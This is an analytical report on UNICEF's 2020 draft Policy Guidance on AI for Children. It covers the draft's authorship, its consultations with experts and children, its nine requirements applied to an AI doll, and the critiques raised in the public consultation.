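# UNICEF's 2020 draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children

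## Who wrote the draft, and why they thought children needed it

The *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* is a set of recommendations from UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children. It tells governments and companies how to respect children's rights when they make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) or build AI systems. UNICEF released draft 1.0 in September 2020, asked for comments and trials, and published revised editions in 2021 and 2025.

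UNICEF's draft *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) is for government policymakers, from national ministries down to local agencies, and businesses, from the executives who write codes of conduct to the teams who write software. UNICEF had social media, educational technology and health diagnosis particularly in mind. It follows the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in using "AI" for any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals people have given it. This broad definition covers a talking toy, a video recommender and a statistical model that helps a welfare office decide who gets support.

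The draft has no legal force. UNICEF calls it a "working document" on the imprint page, accepts no responsibility for errors, and warns that the views are the authors' own and may not match UNICEF's policies.

### The authors and their backers

Four people wrote the draft: Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden; Klara Pigmans of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI; and Steven Vosloo and Melanie Penagos of UNICEF. The acknowledgements don't rank their contributions, but MIT Technology Review's *Why kids need special protection from AI’s influence* (2020) reports that Vosloo "led the drafting". Vosloo was a digital policy specialist who had earlier run UNESCO's mobile learning programme, according to *Steven Vosloo*, a profile from the Family Online Safety Institute. The others contributed too. The draft's account of "responsible AI", for instance, comes from a book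 that Dignum had published the year before.

UNICEF's internal think-tank, the Office of Global Insight and Policy, produced the draft with money and technical support from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The advisory board included people from the World Economic Forum, the engineering standards body IEEE, the consultancy PwC, the children's digital rights charity 5Rights and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an internet research institute. None of the large technology companies had a seat. Harvard also contributed outside the board. Berkman Klein Center's *Draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children* (2020) lists four staff members who informed the text. UNICEF presented the draft at an event on 16 September.

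### The treaty underneath

UNICEF based the draft on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the 1989 UN treaty that sets out the rights of everyone under 18. It is the most widely ratified human rights treaty in the world, according to allAfrica's *New Coalition Puts Children's Rights At the Centre of the AI Age* (2026). Many countries let children consent online to the use of their data from the age of 13, but UNICEF insists that these children still have all their rights under the treaty.

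In the draft, the principle that guides the rest is that public bodies and private companies should act in the child's best interests in everything that concerns children. Article 3 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child is a little weaker. It makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", which leaves room for other considerations.

Article 12 gives children the right to express their views freely in all matters that affect them, and obliges adults to give those views due weight. Vosloo (2019), in *#ai4children workshop recap*, concluded from this that young people must have a voice in any AI policymaking. Vosloo also pointed to the treaty's phrase "evolving capacities", which means that a child's ability to make decisions grows with age, so a rule that suits a five-year-old may be wrong for a teenager.

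Together these articles explain why the authors organised the draft around protection, provision and participation rather than protection alone. The authors reject what they call the traditional welfare approach, in which adults look after passive children.

### The argument

By 2020 there was already plenty of advice on AI. The draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children cites more than 60 countries with AI policy initiatives, mostly about economic growth and competitiveness, and over 160 sets of AI principles. Researchers at the Berkman Klein Center had compared 36 prominent documents and found eight common themes, including privacy, safety and fairness.

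The draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children accepts that the general principles for AI all apply to children, but argues that they require different things when the person affected is a child. An explanation of a system that is clear to adults may mean nothing to a nine-year-old. A health AI system trained on adults' data may recommend a treatment whose risks for children are unknown. Children will also live with the results for longer than adults. They are less able to understand what the technology does, seldom have a way to complain, and often can't correct wrong data about themselves.

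The draft's main evidence that policymakers had missed this is UNICEF's own review of 19 national AI strategies. The draft calls their engagement with children "immature" and says their mentions of children's rights are mostly limited to education, health and privacy. *What do national AI strategies say about children?* (Penagos, 2020) gives more detail, but counts 20 strategies. The reviewers looked for four subjects: better services for children, protection of their data, teaching them about AI, and preparing them for work. One strategy had no meaningful mention of children, and barely a handful spent more than 1,000 words on the four subjects combined. Mentions of children were usually about school or future jobs. The strategies hardly mentioned freedom of expression or protection from discrimination, abuse and exploitation.

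This is decent evidence of inattention, but weaker evidence of anything else. UNICEF's *National AI strategies and children* (2020) describes its method as a literature review and avoids comparing countries because their strategies differed so much in length and maturity. A word count also cannot show that a country's children lack protection, since other laws may protect them. The review itself points to the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives children's personal data specific protection. Vosloo and Penagos, who were writing the draft guidance to fill the gap the review found, were also two of the review's three authors.

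A second argument is that children use systems that nobody designed for them. The draft cites an estimate that children make up at least one-third of internet users. In *Digital Child's Play*, a 2021 UN News interview, Vosloo said that younger children often use social media and video platforms built for "maximum engagement", with profiling based on data that may not represent children. Facial recognition also matches children's faces less reliably than adults'. Even products considered suitable for children can fail them. When the BBC tested two such mental health chatbots in 2018, neither properly handled children's reports of sexual abuse. Writing for Tech Policy Press in 2021, Vosloo and Penagos compared AI with food, car seats and toys, for which society assumes that somebody has considered children's needs.

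The draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children also argues that AI can affect children who may never use it, including those with a poor internet connection. Automated decisions can affect a family's welfare payments or housing application, the quality of a child's health care, or access to a school. The draft explains that agencies train these systems on past cases, which different offices recorded inconsistently and often without important facts. The systems then repeat any bias in the old decisions and may amplify it.

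In the UN News interview, Vosloo said that AI may sort children into "a certain bucket", which may determine what schooling they can get later or what benefits their parents can claim, and could change the direction of their whole lives. In the same interview, Jasmina Byrne, then UNICEF's policy chief, gave the example of an algorithm the British government used in 2020 to predict high school students' final grades. Byrne said the data favoured children from private schools, the results discriminated against many children from minority communities, and the government had to abandon the system.

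Vosloo also argued that good intentions among engineers would not be enough. Profit and ethical incentives often conflict in decisions about AI systems, and a data scientist or developer is in no position to resolve this. Vosloo therefore thought the commitment had to come from top management and senior ministers. This helps explain why UNICEF wrote for the people in charge, although Vosloo hoped the recommendations would filter down to developers.

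The argument that policymakers were neglecting children holds up well, but the evidence of harm is much weaker, consisting largely of single cases and plausible mechanisms. Experts at UNICEF's first workshop in 2019 complained that there was little understanding of how AI affects children's rights, development and well-being. The draft guidance agrees that knowledge of the subject was only beginning, but argues for acting anyway because risks such as privacy infringement will be harder to deal with once they are entrenched.

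The drafters correctly predicted that children's exposure to AI would grow. UNICEF reported its finding in the title of a mid-2026 statement, *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults*. On its current project page, *AI for children*, the agency still writes that evidence is lacking on how AI affects children's social, emotional and cognitive development.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has Chinese government backing, also saw a need for AI principles for children, and published a set closely resembling UNICEF's one day before the draft came out. The similarity is not independent confirmation of UNICEF's view, because MIT Technology Review reported that the two teams had conferred while drafting. It also reported that Yi Zeng, who led the Chinese effort, had spoken at UNICEF's workshop in East Asia.

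### What the authors asked experts and children

The consultations began in New York in June 2019, when over 60 experts spent a day and a half discussing existing AI principles and what they meant for children. They found that even basic terms such as "fairness", "consent" and "transparency" had no agreed definition, and they wanted help in moving from principles to practice. Four more regional workshops followed in Bangkok, Cape Town, Helsinki and São Paulo, according to UNICEF's *AI for children* (2020), a collection of the workshop reports. In all, over 200 people from 39 countries took part, from governments, companies, universities, civil society and UN agencies. A survey for those who could not attend drew 33 responses, including some from Cameroon, Jamaica and Nepal.

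UNICEF and local partners also held nine workshops with almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. Five months after the draft, UNICEF published a fuller account, *Adolescent Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the digital learning specialist Shafika Isaacs. Facilitators explained what AI is, then gave small groups a case to discuss, such as a health chatbot, facial recognition at a school entrance, or software that selects university applicants. Another case was about whether a home assistant that overhears bullying should report it.

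The participants saw the benefits of AI, but they did not want or trust a machine to give health advice or track bullying without a person involved.

The children thought parents should teach them about the risks, since parents had bought the devices. Some doubted that most parents knew enough to do so. Some also worried that parents would not respect their privacy, and Isaacs records disagreement over parental controls for the same reason. One South African participant wanted both privacy and protection, and was "undecided" about a chatbot.

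The two accounts differ in tone on privacy. The draft reports that children worried about AI systems collecting too much data, while some accepted the loss of privacy as a reasonable trade. Isaacs found that most participants had a naïve understanding of AI's risks or none at all, and that some talked freely about handing over personal data to download an app. Both findings can be true, since participants in every workshop could list risks when asked. But someone who read only the draft would probably think the teenagers were more worried than the facilitators found them to be.

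Participants in every location talked about jobs, most of all in Johannesburg, which UNICEF attributed to South Africa's very high youth unemployment. In Chile, one participant hoped AI would create new careers.

Participants in Chile and São Paulo said that adults often consulted them but did not treat them as decision-makers. This complaint also applied to UNICEF's own consultation, and the timing gives it some support. The Chilean sessions, by far the largest, ended on 23 July 2020, less than eight weeks before UNICEF released the draft, so those children probably had little chance to change much in it.

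Policy Guidance on AI for Children acknowledges in an endnote that the children at its workshops were not a representative sample. According to Isaacs's figures, 153 of the 245 participants were in Chile, where the pandemic had forced the organisers online. The two Brazilian workshops had 42 participants, Umeå 26, Johannesburg 15 and New York nine. There was no children's workshop in Asia. Participants were aged 12 to 19, so a few may have been too old to count as children under the Convention, and none were young enough to speak for the small children who play with the AI-enabled toys the draft raises concerns about.

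UNICEF ran all five regional workshops for experts in English, including those in Bangkok and São Paulo, and acknowledges in the same endnote that this may have kept some people from taking part. For the desk research, the four authors read documents only in English, Dutch, Spanish or Portuguese, the languages they spoke, which left out any government policy published only in Chinese, Arabic or French.

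## What the draft asks governments and companies to do

The draft has three layers. At the bottom are three foundations, which the authors took from the Convention. On these they set nine requirements, and under the requirements come 35 recommendations, each with a few sentences of explanation. "Requirement" is a strong word here, since UNICEF only recommends that governments and companies meet them. (Version 3.0 has ten, according to UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*.)

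### The three foundations

Protection, or "do no harm", covers freedom from discrimination, abuse and exploitation. It also covers privacy, which the draft extends to personal data, and a way to complain, in court if necessary, when somebody violates a child's rights. UNICEF wants people to stop AI from harming children and also to use AI to protect them from harm.

Provision, or "do good", covers what children need to grow up well: health care, education, information, rest, leisure and play, with a fair chance for every child. UNICEF wants governments and companies to make full use of AI to meet these needs, but only when it is appropriate, a condition UNICEF calls "critical".

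The draft bases its participation requirement, "include all children", on article 12, the right to be heard. It goes beyond that right by calling for children to play "a leading role" in designing the digital future.

Most of these rights have their own article in the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989): article 2 on discrimination, 16 on privacy, 19 on abuse, 24 on health, 28 on education and 31 on play. The right to a remedy has no general article. The treaty's duties fall on states, and companies cannot sign it, so for companies UNICEF relies on the Children's Rights and Business Principles, a voluntary set of commitments it published in 2012 with Save the Children and the UN Global Compact.

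UNICEF wants AI systems to uphold all these rights at once, but admits that this can mean "striking a delicate balance". For example, a system that recognises childhood illnesses needs records from many children, and each record slightly reduces some child's privacy. UNICEF raises this conflict as a question and doesn't answer it. It advises people to acknowledge such conflicts and work on them openly, and later adds that the use of children's data must be proportional, with enough data for the system to help children but as little as possible beyond that. This rules out careless collection, but doesn't settle how much privacy a better diagnosis is worth or who should decide.

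The draft asks developers to include data from children of different regions, ethnicities and incomes. It also asks for special protection of data about ethnicity and about marginalised groups. These requests probably conflict most for the children UNICEF most wants to help, because a developer can't easily check whether a system works for a minority without knowing which children belong to it.

Article 16 of the United Nations treaty offers some help here that the draft doesn't use. It forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a child's privacy, so a health system with a proper legal basis and a good reason for each item of data would have a fair case.

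### Which systems count

UNICEF's draft guidance applies to a system if children interact with it, if it was designed for them, or if it affects them. A system that meets any one of these conditions is subject to every requirement and recommendation.

The test covers a reading tutor made for schools, a video site that children use although its makers had adults in mind, and software that ranks families' housing applications. What it excludes is less clear, because software that scores parents for loans or sets their working hours also affects their children, and UNICEF gives no minimum size of effect. The test also doesn't sort systems by risk, so the same 35 recommendations apply to a spelling game and a system that helps decide whether to take a child into care. Elsewhere, the draft softens this by letting users adapt the guidance to local conditions and by favouring a risk-based approach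 to governments' impact assessments so that regulation stays proportionate.

UNICEF also wants AI policies to "cater to children as the default users". Policymakers usually write rules for adults and then add something about children, so this would reverse the order. The draft leaves open how they should do this, though it points readers to Britain's Age Appropriate Design code for online services. A regulator could make every service start with settings fit for a child and let adults change them. Or it could make services check ages, which may mean collecting more personal data from everyone.

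### Well-being, inclusion and fairness

The draft often doesn't specify whether a recommendation is for companies or governments. The reader can usually tell from what it requires, since a company can change its own product but only a state can pass a law, write a national curriculum or set up a public body to hear appeals. Five of the 35 recommendations begin with "strive", "seek" or "consider", which makes it hard to tell when anyone has failed to follow them. The draft also mentions two practical tools, a roadmap for policymakers and a "development canvas" for software teams. UNICEF now dates both to 2021, so the draft's first readers may not have had them.

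The first requirement is to support children's development and well-being. UNICEF wants developers to adopt "some measure of improved child well-being as a primary success criterion". A team behind a video app, for instance, could no longer call a feature a success just because children watched for longer. UNICEF suggests existing measures, including an IEEE standard on how autonomous systems affect human well-being. But developers choose the measure, and "a primary" criterion allows others, such as revenue. The same recommendation adds that AI systems should not harm the physical environment, which no developer could fully achieve, since all computing uses energy. For governments, the main task is to base AI strategies on sound knowledge of how AI affects children.

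On inclusion, UNICEF wants all children to be able to use a product, whatever their age, gender, abilities or culture, and wants some of them to help make it. Design teams should include parents, teachers, child psychologists, child rights experts and, "where appropriate", children. The draft "strongly" recommends that children take part in designing any system that is meant for them or is likely to reach or affect them. Its endnotes suggest youth laboratories, joint design sessions and a "shadow board" of young people inside a company. This wording is soft, given that the draft bases children's participation on a right, set out in article 12. The draft asks organisations only to "strive" for diversity among the staff who build and oversee AI.

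The third requirement is fairness and non-discrimination. The draft asks governments to give priority to the most vulnerable children, including girls, refugees, children with disabilities and children from minorities. It asks developers to collect data that represents all the children a system is meant for, check the data's accuracy and consistency, and keep testing and adjusting the algorithm. The recommendation on bias uses the weak phrase "seek to eliminate", which is justified here because, as UNICEF notes, no single technical definition of fairness is best and developers have to weigh several against each other.

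UNICEF tells developers to consider the trade-offs between measures of fairness and to recognise that each measure affects children differently, but gives no rule for choosing between them. Suppose a system flags children at risk of neglect, and neglect is more common in one district than in another. Unless the system is perfect, it can't make its flags equally reliable in both districts while also wrongly flagging the same share of safe families and missing the same share of neglected children, so someone has to choose which kind of equality to give up.

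### Privacy and safety

Under the fourth requirement, on data and privacy, children's data includes the content they create, the information others collect about them and whatever an algorithm infers about them. If a program guesses that a girl is depressed, that guess is part of her data. UNICEF wants children to be able to see, share, control and delete their data as far as their age and maturity allow, but does not want to leave protection entirely to them.

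Parents have to consent for younger children. Because a child's understanding of consent changes, UNICEF wants organisations to revisit that consent "at key developmental stages". An endnote elsewhere divides childhood at about ages 5, 10 and 15, so a company that used those ages would ask again up to three times. The draft gives no age at which the child's answer replaces the parent's.

The draft Policy Guidance also calls for protection for groups. Privacy rules normally protect individuals, but profiling sorts people into groups by ethnicity, location, online behaviour or age. A school authority could keep every pupil's name secret and still mark all the teenagers in one neighbourhood as likely to drop out. UNICEF asks organisations to set clear policies and responsibilities for such risks, though it softens the recommendation by opening with "consider".

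The fifth requirement, safety, depends mostly on child rights impact assessments, which check how a policy or system affects children's rights. UNICEF wants governments to call for these assessments in their AI strategies, even when a public body is only considering buying a system. It also wants developers to assess effects on children, including on their cognitive skills, from planning through to use.

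An assessment achieves little if a bad result has no consequences. The draft therefore asks for thresholds, and for the political will to halt practices that harm children, "even while the same AI systems may be beneficial to other groups". This is perhaps the most demanding sentence in the draft. It comes close to ruling out any practice that harms children, however much it benefits everyone else, which is more than the Convention's best-interests rule requires. But UNICEF doesn't set the thresholds or say who should, so a company could set its own so high that it never has to halt a practice.

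UNICEF also recommends that developers keep testing for security and robustness, with extra checks against hacking. It suggests safety and ethics certificates for systems that affect children, and it wants companies to build AI that identifies abducted children and detects images of child sexual abuse.

### Explanations, human decisions and appeals

The sixth requirement, on transparency, explainability and accountability, has six recommendations, more than any other. UNICEF wants developers to tell children plainly when they are dealing with a machine. Children who use an AI system should also get an age-appropriate explanation, perhaps with animations, of how it works and what it does with their data.

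The draft asks for a human in the loop to make the final decision in matters that shape a child's life, such as a medical diagnosis, a welfare decision or a school application, and for the family to know that AI played a part. The wording here is fairly firm, but the guidance on safety states only that testing "may include requirements for a human in the loop". Neither passage specifies how much time, information or authority the person needs, so an official could comply by approving every recommendation after a few seconds.

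Explanations have limits, especially with small children, and the draft seems to recognize this. It also asks developers to protect children whether or not they understand the system, and never to exploit their lack of understanding. To support this, it suggests encouraging people to report features that may be harmful.

Only governments can carry out the remaining requests. UNICEF wants them to revise their laws and regulations to include children's rights, and to write new ones where none deal with children's data or AI. It also wants oversight bodies that hear appeals, monitor children's safety and correct discriminatory results, with child rights experts involved in the audits. These bodies matter more than their place near the end of the list suggests, because without them a family that objects to a decision would have to complain to the agency or company that made it.

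### Training, schools and money

Under the seventh requirement, UNICEF wants policymakers, senior managers and AI developers to learn about children's rights. The draft says leaders should commit to child-centred AI so that they take it seriously when their own ethics or development teams "raise red flags". It also says governments should base national AI strategies primarily on rights rather than economic incentives.

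The draft also makes a commercial argument to companies. Customers increasingly want safe and trustworthy products, so respecting children's rights can give a firm a competitive advantage and protect its reputation. This is hard to square with Vosloo's comments to UN News about profit and ethics pulling in different directions. If child-centred design were reliably profitable, companies would need much less guidance. The argument is likely to work best for products that parents choose and pay for, and worst for free services that earn money from children's attention.

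The eighth requirement, preparing children for AI, is largely a job for education ministries. UNICEF wants schools to teach basic AI concepts, some programming, the ethics of AI and children's own rights as users, along with critical thinking and emotional intelligence. Schools should take special care to include girls. Teachers need the same knowledge, so the draft asks governments to "consider" a national self-assessment of teachers' AI skills. The model is Brazil, where trainee teachers get a personal score on 12 digital competencies and schools get an overview of their staff.

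Companies can contribute summer camps, school visits and talks. Campaigns should help families discuss what data children may share, and with whom, although the draft acknowledges that some parents lack the time or resources to learn about this. The draft also supports AI in the classroom, but only once evidence shows "benefits of AI systems in education without risks". Few products could meet that condition. An adaptive tutor, for example, has to collect data about its pupils, and the draft treats such collection as a risk in itself.

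The ninth requirement is to create an enabling environment through internet access at home and at school, funding (particularly in poorer countries), research and international cooperation. Governments are responsible for much of this, although companies can fund research and share software, data and models openly. UNICEF wants researchers to involve children, including those who have disabilities or live in rural areas, in studying AI's short- and long-term effects. The draft suggests competitions and awards as incentives, but gives no budgets or deadlines.

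### A talking toy

The draft describes AI toys but doesn't apply its requirements to one, so this report's application of them to a doll is only an illustration. The doll is for four-year-olds, listens through a microphone, answers aloud and sends its recordings to the manufacturer. According to the draft, many such toys send children's conversations and photos to their makers and to third parties, and a permanent internet connection exposes the toys to hackers. Some manufacturers claim that their toys improve literacy, social skills or language, but the draft says these claims need more comparative study. Vosloo told UN News that the recordings can include intimate conversations and often end up on commercial servers.

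The answer to all three scope questions is yes, though one yes would be enough. To meet the well-being requirement, the doll's manufacturer would have to measure something like vocabulary growth, preferably in comparison with children who play with ordinary dolls, and not just count minutes of play. Parents and child psychologists would join the design team. The doll would also have to understand children with different accents, which requires collecting recordings from them, so fairness again conflicts with privacy.

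The manufacturer would have to justify each use of a recording. The doll may need to send a child's words to a server briefly to answer a question, but keeping them for years or passing them to an advertiser would be much harder to justify. Parents would consent at the start and again as the child grew, and the family could delete the doll's recordings. Before and after the launch, the company would test the doll's security against hackers and assess its effects on children's development and social behaviour.

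The doll would also have to tell the child that it is a machine. But UNICEF warns that young children may not understand privacy and may disclose too much, so explanations will do little for a four-year-old. The duty to protect children regardless of what they understand is therefore the most useful one in this case. The rule about human decisions hardly applies, since the doll makes no decisions about the child's schooling or health care. If the manufacturer ignored a complaint, the parents would need an oversight body, which only a government can provide.

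A manufacturer could meet all nine requirements and still sell a doll that sends a child's words to a company. Leiden Law Blog's *Growing up with AI*, a response to the draft, called for a more precautionary approach.

Some governments have gone further. Germany, according to UNICEF, banned some AI toys. In one case, the country's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), took the Cayla doll off the market as a concealed surveillance device. It objected that the doll could record and transmit conversations without the parents' knowledge, and that anyone nearby might listen in if the wireless connection was insecure. The regulator did not mention AI in its statement, so the ban is better evidence about hidden microphones than about AI toys in general.

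Privacy is still a problem with these toys, and Amir (2026), in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users*, reports that their apps collect personal data. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… toy story* reports that in November 2026 the governor of New York State signed a five-year ban on making and selling toys with built-in AI chatbots, after tests in which some toys gave children inappropriate answers and advice on finding matches and knives. The ban starts at the end of February 2027, and Cluley (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, puts the penalty at up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

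## What supporters and critics said in the public consultation

UNICEF launched the draft on 16 September 2020 and accepted public comments through an online form until 16 October. It invited responses from companies, government agencies, charities, international organisations, academics and citizens, including children. In November 2021 UNICEF said it had received 50 submissions.

UNICEF's short summary, *AI policy guidance* (January 2021), describes the responses as "overwhelmingly positive". Most respondents found the purpose of the draft clear and the nine requirements understandable. UNICEF gives no figures for how many understood the requirements or how many agreed with them. It quotes several respondents without naming them, and doesn't say whether any of the individuals who replied were children.

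UNICEF doesn't appear to have published the submissions. Its guidance page links only to the summary, so readers have to rely on UNICEF's own account of the responses. People who respond to a consultation like this also probably care about children's rights already.

Some respondents can be identified from their own websites. Monash University in Australia lists *Castan Centre Submission to UNICEF Guidance on AI and Children* (O'Sullivan, Wallingford and colleagues, 2020), dated the last day of the consultation, but the entry gives only names and keywords. The charity 5Rights had a more direct way to give its views, through its seat on UNICEF's advisory board. UNICEF reports that private companies also responded, but doesn't name them.

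### What supporters wanted added

One respondent called the draft "extremely welcome" and thought the nine requirements could encourage practical work in children's best interests. Most suggestions in UNICEF's summary would add to the requirements rather than replace them.

Respondents wanted a bigger role for parents and teachers, because children encounter AI mostly at home and at school. They asked for guidelines on how these adults should handle AI, and for short courses on data, consent and privacy. UNICEF had already proposed awareness campaigns and teacher training, but it wrote the draft for governments and companies, so parents would have found little in it to use.

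Several respondents asked for explicit recommendations on children with disabilities, children from marginalised groups, very young children, sexual exploitation, and victims or witnesses of violence. One feared that a risk profile could follow a child victim for life. For example, if a welfare agency's software links witnessing violence at home to getting into trouble later, a girl who gave evidence against her father could get a high risk score because of what he did. UNICEF had warned about profiling in general, but none of its 35 recommendations is about treating victims' records differently. Complaints about gaps continued for years. *SproutBench* (2025), which presents a safety test for language models used by young people, mentions criticism that the guidance pays too little attention to gender and adolescence.

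Some respondents wanted the guidance to cover other digital platforms as well as AI. UNICEF had already acknowledged in the draft that it is hard to discuss AI separately from the products that contain it. Others wanted incentives for governments to act and a way to ensure that they did, though UNICEF can suggest incentives but cannot force a government to act.

The top recommendation was to include children. Respondents wanted children to initiate and share in decisions about the policies that affect them, rather than just "being heard". One respondent wanted children to help interpret the data that others collect about them.

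The best-documented supportive submission came from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US organisation that advises governments and companies. FPF asked UNICEF to allow for how much childhood differs between countries, and to address the problems of marginalised children, for whom AI may create or worsen prejudice. It also wanted more emphasis on children as active participants in developing AI, and on teaching them digital skills and citizenship. These requests closely match UNICEF's summary, which is some reason to trust its account of what supporters said. FPF also thought the guidance could include strategies and tools to show people how to apply the requirements, and critics complained that these were missing.

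### The critique from Leiden

Simone van der Hof and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, scholars at Leiden University's law school, published their main points on the Leiden Law Blog on 20 October, four days after the deadline. They welcomed the draft as the start of a discussion and called a child-centred approach essential. But they thought UNICEF had moved too quickly to discussing how children could safely enjoy AI's benefits, without first establishing that AI would do them much good.

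UNICEF listed education among AI's key opportunities. Van der Hof and Fosch-Villaronga had taught online for months during the pandemic and found it exhausting. They worried that fully digital schooling would leave pupils solitary and alienated. They thought personalised learning might help, but not self-evidently. They also thought the passage on health barely mentioned children and seemed to imply that better care requires less privacy.

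Some critics objected to the eighth requirement, to prepare children for AI, because it presents AI as inevitable. They wanted designers and governments to start with the problem, then consider whether technology was the solution and, if so, which technology. They also saw a growing social divide in which children from privileged families get human attention and everyone else has to accept software.

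They argued for precaution because the effects of AI on children may become clear only much later, and a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late to help the children concerned. They cited as a model the Council of Europe's recommendation to ban automated profiling unless it serves the child's best interests or an overriding public interest, with safeguards.

The two scholars also complained that UNICEF never specified how children are vulnerable to AI, beyond noting that children are still developing. They gave the example of emotion-reading software, which may not work on anyone and seems to work especially badly on children. And they wanted UNICEF to discuss the technology industry's power over children's lives, including surveillance and economic exploitation.

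Some of this criticism is unfair. The Leiden scholars found no reference to children's dignity in the draft, but UNICEF does describe children as "human beings with dignity". It also calls current methods of sensing emotion questionable, and writes about "asymmetries of power and knowledge", the commercial agendas behind AI systems, and economic exploitation through profiling and marketing. But UNICEF did little with these observations. None of its recommendations would limit how much money a company makes from children's attention, and one presents child-centred AI as a market opportunity.

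UNICEF's January summary doesn't mention the doubts about need, company power or precaution that the Leiden scholars had submitted, so someone who read only the summary wouldn't learn that anybody had questioned whether children need AI. A four-minute summary has to leave things out, and a few critical submissions among 50 would be consistent with "overwhelmingly positive".

### Whether AI is needed

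Critics said UNICEF assumed that AI has benefits. UNICEF's reply is that people should use AI only when it is "appropriate". This answers the criticism for schools, because the draft also asks for evidence of benefits without risks. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to bring in the software, which is close to what the critics wanted.

The reply is weak elsewhere because UNICEF doesn't define "appropriate" or say who decides what is. A system can also be appropriate without being needed. A school considering a chatbot for lonely pupils could follow the draft by testing the chatbot for safety, protecting the data and asking parents for consent, without ever comparing it with a part-time counsellor. The impact assessments UNICEF recommends start from an AI system that somebody has already proposed.

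The draft doesn't contain a real precautionary rule. UNICEF asks for the political will to halt harmful practices, but only after someone has found the harm. With so little evidence on how AI affects children's development, a strict precautionary rule could hold back nearly everything, perhaps including the robotic exoskeletons and feeding assistants that the Leiden scholars wanted more children to have. The scholars don't say how much uncertainty is too much. The Council of Europe's approach to profiling is easier to apply because it bans one practice and names the exceptions.

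UNICEF has since moved towards the critics. Its own AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 puts "necessity and proportionality" first among five principles. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend*, on chatbots and AI companions, calls for regulation to become preventive rather than reactive. According to 5Rights' *Children are not test subjects*, UNICEF and 12 other bodies endorsed a joint statement stressing rigorous tests of AI systems before deployment.

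### How much weight children's views can bear

Supporters wanted children to share in decisions, but the Leiden scholars doubted that children could judge the risks. They also thought parents might be so invested in finding a solution for their child that they would overlook the technology's drawbacks. They wanted UNICEF to explain how and to what extent children's input is necessary or desirable.

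UNICEF relies on article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives children the right to be heard. This is a good reply to the doubt about children's competence, because the right doesn't depend on understanding an AI system, and many adults don't understand these systems either. But article 12 doesn't give children a right to decide, so the shared decision-making that respondents asked for would need a separate argument, which UNICEF doesn't provide.

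A project at a British special school suggests how children's input can be useful. *UNICEF Guidance on AI for Children* (Lemaignan, Newbutt and colleagues, 2021) describes applying all nine requirements to Pepper, a 1.2-metre robot that spent three weeks in a school corridor used by about 50 pupils aged 13 to 16. Earlier researchers had often used robots to teach autistic children social skills, but focus groups at this school asked more for support and well-being. The team therefore gave the robot behaviours such as telling jokes, playing calm music and cuddling.

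Adults managed the risks by keeping the robot offline, storing no video or sound, and meeting teachers every day to discuss any problems. This division of labour addresses much of the Leiden concern. But these teenagers had a robot in front of them, and it is harder to see what a child could contribute to the design of a welfare algorithm that works out of sight.

*ChildAI-Gov* (2026), which describes an AI system for checking education companies' policies, says that regulation still treats children mainly as objects of protection. If that is right, the supporters have so far gained little of the shared decision-making they wanted.

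### High-level requirements and practical work

The Leiden scholars thought the draft was far from the practical guidance it was meant to be. They cited, for example, the slogan under the requirement on non-discrimination, "AI must be for all children". A school could satisfy this slogan and still discriminate by using the same biased exam-marking software on every pupil. The text beneath the slogan does forbid discrimination, and the scholars conceded that the detailed part of the draft was "much more revealing".

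In its defence, UNICEF says the guidance "must remain high-level" so that people can adapt it to local conditions, with two practical tools to help them. *Ethics as a service* (2021) gives this approach some support, comparing ethical principles for AI to a constitution, which provides a foundation and leaves the details to legislation. But it also argues that developers need tools to turn principles into technical specifications, and UNICEF's own tools seem to have come late. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, reports that most organisations are reluctant to adopt vaguely defined principles, and cites "fairness" and "human dignity" as terms that are hard to apply. Abhishek Gupta, who discussed UNICEF's effort in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, liked the idea of explaining the guidelines to children but wanted pilots to show whether the guidelines protect children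 in practice.

The robot project is evidence in UNICEF's favor. Under the fairness requirement, Lemaignan and colleagues described large picture buttons that let pupils who don't speak answer the robot, and a location where any pupil could approach it. However, they had set out to show that the requirements were suitable, and they had no product to sell. They also found that the guidance only partly covers the issues raised by robots, which move around and touch people.

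In *Is the public sector ready for child-centred AI?*, Briggs, Aitken and Leslie report on 14 interviews they held with British public sector organisations in the summer of 2021 as part of a pilot. The organisations wanted the guidance to be easier to act on, with specific recommendations for each sector, and were unsure which of the many documents on children and AI to use. The problem has persisted since the draft. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) is an attempt to turn the requirements of version 3.0 into indicators that an auditor could check.

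The critics have a stronger case than UNICEF on whether the draft gives the "concrete recommendations" UNICEF promised. But UNICEF was right that a single text for every country can't give detailed instructions to a hospital or an app developer.

### Rules for children or rules for everyone

The Leiden scholars said that much of the draft applies equally to adults. For example, they argued that properly enforcing data protection law would help parents as well as children, because parents find the "data jungle" just as hard to understand. UNICEF replied that the same principles require different things for children.

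*Guidelines to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children* (Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos, 2022) compared the nine requirements in the 2021 edition of UNICEF's guidance with a 69-question checklist about AI in general from the European Commission's expert group. Nearly everything matched. The main topic missing from the European checklist was education about AI, so UNICEF's guidance added few topics.

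But the same topic can matter more for children. The researchers asked four experts to rate, from one to three, how often each question on the European checklist applies to children and how much it matters for them. Multiplying the two averages gave a risk score out of 9. Human agency, people's ability to make their own decisions, scored 6.45, and all four experts gave it the highest rating for importance. Auditability scored only 2.17. Four experts are very few, and the study was about chatbots and voice assistants, but the scores suggest where a team working for children should put its effort.

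Escobar-Planas and colleagues also collected the kind of detail that the Leiden scholars found lacking in the draft. Children's high-pitched voices and distinctive speech rhythms cause problems for speech recognition. Children also tend to see conversational agents as friends, which may influence how much personal data they disclose.

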